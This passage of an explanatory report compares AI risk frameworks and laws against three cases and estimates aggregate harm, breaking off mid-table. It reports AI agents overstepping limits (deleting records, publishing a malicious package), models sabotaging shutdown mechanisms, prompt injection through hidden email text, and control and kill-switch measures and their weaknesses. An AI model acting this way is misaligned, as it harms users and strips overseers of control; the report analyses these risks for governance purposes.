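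NIST offers this grouping as one possibility and notes that some risks belong to more than one group. It is more useful to consider the scope of every risk, whatever its group. Information Security is then a misuse risk that can affect one company or a whole economy, and monoculture is a technical fault with ecosystem scope. The filing case still has no category, but this approach keeps an assessor from overlooking the societal harm that risks in the other categories can cause.

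### The decision to leave out "speculative risks"

NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence. It left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems, though it said later updates could add more risks. As Miller reports, NIST explained that unknown risks are hard to estimate because outsiders can see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI is still immature.

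The matching passage in the April 2024 draft had no such statement and came closer to covering uninstructed actions. NIST included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under Human-AI Configuration. It explained that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards, so that it would not operate as intended. An office agent that emptied a folder when asked to tidy it could have fitted that description.

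In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (June 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked NIST to add a separate misalignment category to the draft profile. This would have covered unwanted goal-directed behaviour, deception and the use of agents without appropriate safeguards. MIRI argued that such failures need different tests and precautions from problems like over-reliance. It also pointed out that they can arise without any interaction between a person and the system, so they don't belong under Human-AI Configuration.

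The Center for AI Policy objected that the profile did not mention AI agents escaping human control. It reasoned that writing a strategic plan is not fundamentally different from writing an essay, so a system that can generate text can also generate plans to act on. It expected agents to become as common as ordinary chatbots within a few years.

In the final version, NIST instead removed the wording on misalignment from the definition of Human-AI Configuration and did not create a new category. Misalignment is now mentioned only in passing, in an appendix. Some of MIRI's smaller proposals were more successful, and at least four of the final actions use almost the same words as its comments. One is to set up warnings for when people start using a system in a new domain where earlier assumptions about safety may not hold. But NIST did not adopt MIRI's advice that organisations watch for the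 cumulative effects of many actions, which are easy to miss in a small sample. That advice would have been useful for assessing total harm.

There was a reasonable case for leaving out AI takeover. Organisations with limited staff need guidance on problems they are likely to have, and MIRI itself accepted that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. MIRI answered the charge of speculation by saying that leading AI developers were monitoring these risks and prominent academics were concerned about them. This showed that informed people took the risks seriously, but not that any harm had occurred.

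However, NIST did not apply its standard evenly. Its section on chemical and biological weapons begins with what AI may make possible in the future. NIST cites research that found models offered minimal help beyond a search engine, and acknowledges that some of the abilities it describes were beyond existing tools. The category still belongs in the profile because the potential harm is so large, but the same reasoning could have justified including autonomous action.

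The evidence has also changed since 2024. The false police tip and the malicious software package of 2026 are documented cases of harmful actions that nobody instructed, so an update that kept the 2024 standard would have good reason to include such actions. An AI takeover would still be speculative under that standard, because no agent in those incidents is known to have kept operating after people tried to stop it.

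### Suggested actions that reach beyond one organisation

Each suggested action in the profile has a code that begins with an abbreviation of its function, such as GV for Govern or MP for Map. Apart from the actions on energy and the environment, the following seven come closest to addressing harm outside the organisation that carries them out.

| Action | What the organisation does | Limit for estimating total harm |
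|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-005 | Ranks its risks, possibly with special levels for issues such as monoculture | It may not know who else relies on the same model |
| GV-1.3-006 | Reconsiders its risk tolerance where large-scale harm could occur | Each organisation still sets its own limit |
| GV-2.1-001 | Reports incidents to the people affected, for example through public databases | Harm without a distinct incident may go unreported |
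| GV-4.3-003 | Checks that organisations and individuals share information about negative impacts | Nobody has the job of adding the reports together |
| MP-1.1-002 | Considers effects on public safety, communities and democratic institutions | The review covers one system in one setting |
| MP-2.2-002 | Looks for harm to outsiders when its system interacts with external networks | The emphasis is on the provenance of content |
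| MS-3.3-001 | Assesses how AI-generated content affects different social and economic groups | It covers content and not actions |

An organisation could do all of this conscientiously and still learn little about the total harm. In the filing case, a company's agents might send 20 of the 12,000 submissions each week, or one in 600. MP-2.2-002 should lead the company to ask whether its agents burden anyone else. It would find that if they stopped, the backlog would still grow by 980 a week instead of 1,000, and it could sensibly conclude that its own effect is small.

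Every other company could reach the same conclusion. Somebody has to count the submissions from all the companies to reveal the problem, and solving it may require dividing a limit among them. The profile contains no action for either task. The public office could count the submissions, but the profile is mainly for organisations that build or use AI, and the office appears in it only as an affected party that might give feedback.

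In an appendix, NIST recognises that AI incidents can occur in the aggregate, and gives systemic discrimination as its example. But the minimum criteria it suggests for an incident report include the system's ID and the date of the incident. The filing case would be difficult to report this way because it involves thousands of systems and no particular date. NIST also acknowledges that gaps in measurement make ecosystem-level and long-term risks difficult to estimate precisely.

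Another action, MS-1.1-009, helps with that uncertainty by having organisations record the risks they can't measure, explain why they can't, and include them in marginal risk. MIRI had similarly commented that nobody should assume a risk is small just because it is hard to measure. An assessor of aggregate harm who can't estimate the correction *I* should therefore give a range or mark it as unknown, because leaving it out of the sum would treat it as zero.

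### AI 800-1 and the definitions of October 2026

The 2024 profile has no confirmed replacement. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework after an update on September 30, 2026, along with a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. US agencies now use "super intelligence" (SI) as their name for AI in general, so in these documents the term does not refer only to systems more capable than people.

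Another document, AI 800-1, covers foundation models that people could use for both good and harm. NIST's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, released the first draft in July 2024. According to Miller, the draft set out seven approaches for developers, such as anticipating misuse, preventing model theft and responding to misuse after release. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared in January 2025.

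NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on AI 800-1 until March 15 of that year. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the agency as processing those comments from that date, and there is no confirmed final version. AI 800-1 is relevant to the intrusion case, but because it concerns deliberate misuse, even a final version would not fill the gaps for office agents or filing.

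NIST has separate documents on measuring uplift and on monitoring systems after release (AI 800-4 and IR 8621), and researchers at Berkeley have written their own profile for agents. The most useful addition for classification is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026. It defines a control incident and a near-miss.

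A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Implicit policies count too. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting action as instructed.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The same event can be both, as with the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. A control incident can also be unrelated to computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the manipulation of physical equipment.

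The two definitions can be applied together to events like those in the three cases.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct an agent to break into a company | No, because they instructed it | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email makes an office agent leak files | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| An office agent deletes another department's records on its own | Yes, if the action is significant | Possibly, because it makes information unavailable |
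| An office agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes, if the action is significant | Not necessarily |
| Agents add 2,000 valid submissions a week | No | No |

The definition of a control incident therefore provides most of what was missing in the office-agent case. A firm can use "control incident" as the common label for uninstructed actions and keep the twelve risks for describing the harm. It can apply the label without determining whether the agent made a mistake or pursued an unintended goal, which often takes a long investigation.

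The definition can still miss small mistakes, because it covers only "significant" actions and the agencies have left a scoring system for severity to future work. A firm might reasonably decide that one misfiled document is insignificant. If 100,000 firms each leave out ten such mistakes a year, the count will miss a million. An assessor who wants the total should therefore also record minor uninstructed actions that do not qualify as control incidents.

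The definition also depends on the operator having a policy to break. Most offices have an implicit rule against deleting other people's records. But an operator that permits its agent to do whatever increases sales has set few limits, so harm to customers or competitors may not meet the definition. Such harm would have to be classified under one of the twelve risks, if any of them fits.

A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an office agent might try to delete the records but lack permission. Near-misses are useful because they are likely to be more common than serious incidents. A firm that sees 200 blocked attempts in a year and no successful ones learns that its agents have a harmful tendency and that its access controls are holding, so it knows to expect incidents if somebody loosens those controls.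 But NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and say only that the guidance may also apply to those that deploy them.

### NIST in a comparison of 16 frameworks

In 2026, NIST also asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. One response, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share memory, use tools and pass work to one another.

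Some of these threats resemble familiar office problems. A manager may see only a button labelled "Update customer record", which hides direct changes to a live database. When several agents are involved, one screen might show three tools and another four, while no screen shows the full sequence of eleven. A system may also automatically approve requests that nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit one on Friday evening with a two-hour limit and have it approved before anyone returns on Monday.

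Nguyen and colleagues sorted the threats into nine categories and scored each of the 16 frameworks on every threat, using a three-point scale. They expected an average of at least 2. Non-determinism, where an agent may behave differently each time it does the same task, had the lowest average at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. No framework covered most of the threats in any category.

The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. It also ranked first for system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation. NIST's guidance did not rank first overall or in any of these three phases. The averages suggest that the scale runs from 1 to 3. If so, 65.3% corresponds to an average score of about 1.96,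 just below the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

The method gives good reason to treat the scores cautiously. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a technical description of agent systems. One professional with an NVIDIA certification did the first review, and the wider literature survey was still in progress. A model can search for possible faults more exhaustively than most people, but it can also describe the same fault several times. At least two entries on the list concern tools that run invisibly when a user accepts a suggestion, and each duplicate gives extra weight to the same gap.

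The prompts also put NIST at a disadvantage. They required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already covered in NIST's publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework. This helped keep the list focused on what is new about groups of agents, but it also removed many of the threats on which NIST would have scored well. A low score would therefore not show that NIST's guidance is weak overall.

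The scores also don't measure how much harm each threat would cause. A framework gets as much credit for covering an obscure fault as for covering one that affects millions of agents. A company may also adopt a framework without following it. None of the nine categories concerns the overload of outside institutions, so a framework could get full marks without having a category for the filing case.

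## Classifying the same capabilities under laws, company policies and other frameworks

NIST's generative AI profile is voluntary, so a company whose risks fit none of its categories faces no consequences. Under a law or a company policy, somebody must act when a risk meets the definition, for example by publishing a report or delaying a release. Legislators and companies therefore have good reason to define risks narrowly. Most of them started from a very large harm and asked which models could cause it. That approach works better for a single disaster than for damage that builds up across many deployments.

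### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense than a risk to society as a whole. Its definition has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
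3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Regulators can also consider other evidence. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of a state bill, quotes a list that includes the model's energy use, its results in capability tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The number of business users roughly indicates *n*, the number of deployments, but it only helps regulators decide which models need attention, and nobody has to add up the harm from those businesses.

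The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. If developers of the most advanced models sign it, they must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their models could create.

The intrusion case clearly belongs under cyber offence. How well the office-agent case fits under loss of control depends on the scale of the damage. One emptied folder is at most weak evidence of a loss of control, but if a shared fault made agents at thousands of firms delete records in the same week, the damage would have both the reach and the spread along the value chain that the Act describes.

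The filing case also has reach and harms a public institution. But it probably isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model can write a valid objection to a planning decision.

The Act also places its duties on the developer of each model. Suppose five developers' models each produce 400 of the 2,000 extra submissions a week. Any one model alone would bring the weekly total to 10,400, within the office's capacity of 11,000, so each developer could truthfully report that its own model does no harm to the office.

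### California's single-incident test

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Either must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

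- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident test excludes most harm spread over many events. Suppose criminals use intrusion agents to break into 1,000 companies in a year, at a cost of $2 million each. The total of $2 billion is twice the law's threshold, but each break-in reaches only 0.2% of it. The law does not define "single incident", so a court might have to decide whether 1,000 break-ins through the same software flaw are one incident or 1,000.

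The condition about human oversight could exclude even a very large attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the operators approved the break-ins but spent only minutes on work that took the agent hours. A court could reasonably treat those approvals as either meaningful supervision or a formality. An attack is less likely to meet the definition if the criminals check their agent's work more often, even though the victims lose just as much.

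In the office-agent case, a million mistakes costing $2,000 each would also add up to $2 billion, though none would be a catastrophic incident. An agent that deletes records might be evading its user's control, but deleting them is neither theft nor extortion. The filing case meets no part of the definition, because the submissions are lawful, the users asked for them, and the harm is delay.

The definition is narrow partly because a broader bill had failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations. They advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, which they described as risk beyond what society was used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justifies SB 53's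 list of behaviours on these grounds, because each behaviour used to require expert knowledge.

Legislators narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some types of incident reportable only if they result in harm.

The committee explains the list of behaviours but not why the harm must come from a single incident. One likely advantage is that investigators can trace one event to a particular model, whereas they would find it very hard to tell which developer was responsible for a rise in extortion across a state. This requirement also keeps ordinary crime out of a law about new dangers, but it excludes harm that grows with the number of deployments.

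SB 53 handles one problem with baselines well. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk because a competitor's model already gives the same answer.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, even for risks it classes as catastrophic. Large developers must publish a framework describing their capability thresholds and safeguards, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance,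 and that a company can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for flexible safeguards but a less convincing one against independent checks, since outsiders can check a flexible commitment as easily as a fixed one.

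The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Most types of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published appears to fall outside all these types, because it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but an assessor can't use them to count events of this size.

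### New York and the bills in Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. According to ARI, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

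The amended act defines catastrophic risk the same way California's does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The three cases therefore get the same result in both states. But New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, so a specialist agency will be responsible for enforcement. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI.

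Congress has not passed a comparable law, but members had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
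| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |

All three could address the intrusion case through tests of a model's cyber skills before its release. The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to the office-agent case. If an agent deleted a customer's records without instruction, the customer could have a claim against the model's developer, even if the loss was far below $1 billion. Such liability could deal with many small harms one at a time, but only if victims notice them and think they are worth a claim, and a person who loses $50 probably won't sue.

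The filing case is harder to cover, because the agent would work properly in tests and the users intended every submission. Timing is also a problem because, as Hashim and colleagues note, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

### Company capability thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, but lets them choose what those thresholds are. The 2025 versions of the three best-known company policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had thresholds for different abilities.

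| Policy | Abilities with thresholds | What a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and reasoning that could undermine human control | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a review of whether safeguards are adequate |
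| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, AI research | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft |

All three companies treated the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, since a model that speeds up its own development could soon pass the other thresholds. They differed more on autonomous action. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and self-replication as research areas but set no thresholds for them. Google DeepMind set levels for reasoning that could help a model escape oversight, but called this approach exploratory.

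OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds that cover the intrusion case. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", which shows that models can now reach the highest of these levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, but the company still tested for cyber skills.

Capability thresholds can miss harms that take little ability to cause, as the office-agent case shows. Deleting a folder requires very little ability, so an agent that does it without permission may be far below every threshold. The harm comes from the agent's propensity to exceed its task and from its access to the records. A more capable model might cause less of this harm if it better recognises what the user meant.

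The filing case falls short for the same reason, and OpenAI's criteria would exclude it anyway. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved thresholds for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be sudden or impossible to remedy, and a backlog that grows by 1,000 submissions a week is neither. Each policy also examines one model at a time, and policymakers would need to decide whether thresholds should limit total harm instead.

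A company can also change its own thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts, warns that self-regulation may fail. It cites a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and an analysis by Coggins and colleagues that concluded OpenAI's 2025 framework did not guarantee any particular safeguards. An assessor should therefore record which version of a policy applied when a company released a model, because the same result could trigger different duties a year later.

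### A profile for agents and its critics

Company thresholds mostly concern what a model can do before release, but harm in the office-agent case depends more on how a firm sets up and supervises the agent afterwards. The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile (2026), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, addresses this and extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It covers several risks that have no category of their own in NIST's generative AI profile, such as agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude.

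The Berkeley framework also sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5. NIST's categories do not record autonomy, so an assessor can add the Berkeley level to them. For example, two incidents in NIST's Information Security category might be recorded as L1 and L4.

The profile recommends that firms give each agent only the permissions it needs. It also recommends checkpoints at which a person reviews the agent's work, for example after a set time without supervision, after a set number of calls to outside software, or when a request falls outside the agent's scope. If an agent crosses a danger threshold, the system should shut it down automatically, with manual shutdown as a last resort.

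Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls this the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that its controls would often fail. An agent can search, delegate and act within a single run, so it may have made the important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. Shutting it down may not stop other agents that it has already given tasks and access keys. Fixed permissions also don't suit agents that choose new tools as they work. The article notes that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100.

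The objection to checkpoints is convincing when elapsed time or a number of calls triggers them. An agent can delete a folder with one command, so a review after every 50 calls would usually come too late. The objection is weaker when a request outside the agent's scope triggers the checkpoint, because the software can hold that request until somebody approves it.

Stanford Law School's article recommends an alternative set of 48 controls by the same writer, including human approval before risky actions and a filter that blocks any action not on an approved list. Somebody has to write that list in advance, so the filter has some of the same difficulty as fixed permissions. Still, a firm could sensibly combine the two approaches by denying the agent permission to delete other departments' files and requiring approval for any deletion that the permissions allow.

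Neither approach would help much in the filing case, because each submission is within the agent's scope and the user has already approved it. The Stanford controls limit how often an agent can act, but a limit of ten submissions a week would not affect 2,000 people who each file one. Both approaches would also do little in the intrusion case, because criminals won't adopt controls that slow them down.

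### Sorting risks by cause and effect

Researchers have also classified AI risks without attaching legal duties to them, so they have less reason to exclude small or diffuse harms. The 2025 International AI Safety Report has three broad categories, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Malicious use is deliberate harm. Malfunctions occur when a model causes harm despite being used as intended. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment of and reliance on AI.

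The 2026 edition keeps these categories, and each of the three cases fits one of them. The intrusion case is malicious use. The office-agent case is a malfunction, whether or not the cause was an honest error. The filing case meets the definition of a systemic risk because it arises only from widespread use, but it is not among the report's examples. The 2026 edition lists effects on labour markets and on human autonomy, and the 2025 edition listed others, such as market concentration and single points of failure. A reader who relied on the examples alone could easily miss the filing case, and NIST's ecosystem group also omits it.

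The MIT AI Risk Repository is much more detailed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues created it (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) because people use the same term for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. They searched more than 17,000 articles and asked experts for suggestions. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

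Slattery and colleagues sort these risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies a risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks by kind into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The three cases could be classified as follows.

| Case | Cause | Intent | Timing | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
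| Criminals direct an intrusion agent | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| An office agent deletes records | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | Lack of capability or robustness, or AI pursuing its own goals |
| Agents overload a public office | Human or "Other" | Unintentional | After deployment | Multi-agent risks, but a poor fit |

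The causal taxonomy fits the office-agent case well, because an unintentional outcome that an AI system causes after deployment is close to the definition of an uninstructed action. The domain taxonomy is harder to apply, because a mistake would go under capability or robustness, while an agent with an unintended goal would go under AI pursuing its own goals. A firm can enter the causal labels immediately and choose the subdomain after an investigation.

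No subdomain fits the filing case well. Multi-agent risks include conflict, collusion and cascading failures, but the agents in this case share only a queue and don't need to interact or even run at the same time. Neither taxonomy includes the number of systems that contribute to a harm, so an assessor who wants to know the total harm has to record that number separately.

Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, which helps explain why so many classifications deal badly with how deployments interact. The percentage measures how often researchers wrote about these risks, so it doesn't show that the risks are small.

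### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to compare the repository's 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

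Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the harm that a risk might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this for two futures, one in which organisations and governments carried on as before and one in which they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

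| Risk | Average severity without new precautions (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | More than 5% |

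These were the five most severe risks, though their severity scores are too close to give the order much weight. Autonomous and societal risks both ranked high. Dangerous capabilities include cyber skills, deception and self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are societal risks that no test of a single model would reveal. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them.

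Multi-agent risks were not among the top five, although 109 of the experts claimed expertise in them. Overreliance ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. They may have been thinking of harm that is common but rarely catastrophic, which ranks low on a severity scale even if the total harm is large.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for each of 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap and one event could count under several. A cyberattack with an AI-built weapon, for example, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Treating the risks as independent would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely.

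The financial threshold also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues set it at $10 billion in a pilot test, then raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold. The 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore include a steady rise in ordinary extortion as well as one enormous attack. SB 53 would cover the extortion only if a single incident passed the law's own threshold.

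The group was also likely to be more worried than most, because people who study AI risks for a living and volunteer for a survey about them may have chosen the field out of concern. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own specialities, so some estimates came from as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. They say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so where the experts said 20%, a forecaster might say something closer to 2%.

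The survey is more useful for comparing risks than for its percentages, and even the comparison dates from before the incidents of 2026. The experts agreed most clearly that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. In the filing case, applicants who wait longer are affected even if they have never used an agent.

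### Coverage of the three cases

The frameworks differ least on the intrusion case and most on the filing case. The legally binding ones mostly count harm by incident or by model, so an assessor can't get the total harm by collecting the reports they require.

| Framework | Intrusion case | Office-agent case | Filing case | How it counts harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, as cyber offence | Only if a fault spreads widely or people lose control | Probably not, because weaker models can do the same | Per model, taking account of reach |
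| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only for one very large incident with no meaningful human oversight | Only for one very large incident of a listed kind | No | Per incident |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Through tests of cyber skills | Only if tests reveal the tendency | Unlikely | Per model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Through tests of cyber skills | Yes, through liability | Unlikely | Per model in tests, per action for liability |
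| Company thresholds | Yes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Mostly not, because the task needs little ability | No | Per model |
| Berkeley profile | Little, because criminals won't adopt it | Yes | No | Per agent system |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, as malicious use | Yes, as a malfunction | Yes by definition, but not among its examples | No count |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes | Yes, but the subdomain depends on the cause | Cause only | No count |
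| Delphi study | Yes | Yes, under two possible risks | No clear category | Apparently in total, over five years |

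## Estimating total harm from the risk of one deployment

Most laws and company policies count harm one incident or one model at a time, so an assessor who wants the total has to calculate it. The basic calculation is a multiplication. Most of the work is finding the inputs, especially the probability of a failure so rare that it may never occur in a test, and allowing for failures that happen together. Every input in the office-agent and intrusion calculations is an assumption, so the results illustrate the method but are not estimates of actual losses.

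### From one task to all deployments

In the office-agent case, the expected harm in a year is:

*H = n × t × p × h*

Here *n* is the number of deployments, *t* is the number of tasks each performs in a year, *p* is the probability that a task causes harm, and *h* is the average loss when it does. The formula leaves out the correction *I* for interaction between deployments.

| Input | Assumed value | Evidence that could replace the assumption |
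|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 73 million | Licences and installation counts |
| Tasks per deployment per year | 1,000 | Usage logs |
| Probability of harm per task | 1 in 100,000 | Tests and incident reports |
| Average loss per harmful event | $2,000 | Repair bills and insurance claims |

With these inputs, the agents carry out 73 billion tasks a year and cause 730,000 harmful events, which cost $1.46 billion. A single deployment causes one harmful event per century on average, so its expected loss is $20 a year. A firm that paid a manager for an hour to prevent that loss would probably spend more than it saved. Each firm can therefore reasonably decide to do nothing, but if they all do, the full $1.46 billion loss will recur every year.

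Errors in the inputs multiply too. If all four inputs were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 81. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each stay within a factor of three 95% of the time. The total then stays within a factor of nine 95% of the time, a range of about $160 million to $13 billion. An assessor should publish this range as well as the central figure.

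The average loss is easy to underestimate because a few large losses can make up much of it. If 999 of every 1,000 mistakes cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $2,000. But a sample of 100 mistakes has about a 90% chance of including no million-dollar loss, and the average in that sample would be $1,000. An insurer's largest claims may therefore be more informative than a bigger sample of ordinary ones.

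### Many deployments at low risk

In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose that 1 million of the 73 million office deployments have very broad permissions and cause harm once in 10,000 tasks, ten times as often as the rest. Those 1 million deployments would cause 100,000 harmful events a year, while the other 72 million would cause 720,000.

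A regulator who made the riskiest deployments completely safe would prevent 100,000 events. Reducing the failure rate of the others by 20% would prevent 144,000. Such broad measures help the population a great deal but offer little to each person who takes part, a drawback Rose called the prevention paradox. The 20% reduction would save a typical firm $4 a year, so few firms would pay for it themselves.

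If the deployments with broad permissions instead failed once in 1,000 tasks, they would cause a million events a year and be the larger source of harm. In the intrusion case, a few thousand attackers cause all the harm, so a measure applied equally to every user of the same model would mostly affect people who were never going to attack anyone.

### Subtracting the baseline

Criminals broke into networks before they had agents, so the harm that agents add is the total harm from break-ins with agents minus the total without them. Each total is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average loss per success.

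| Assumed input or result | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
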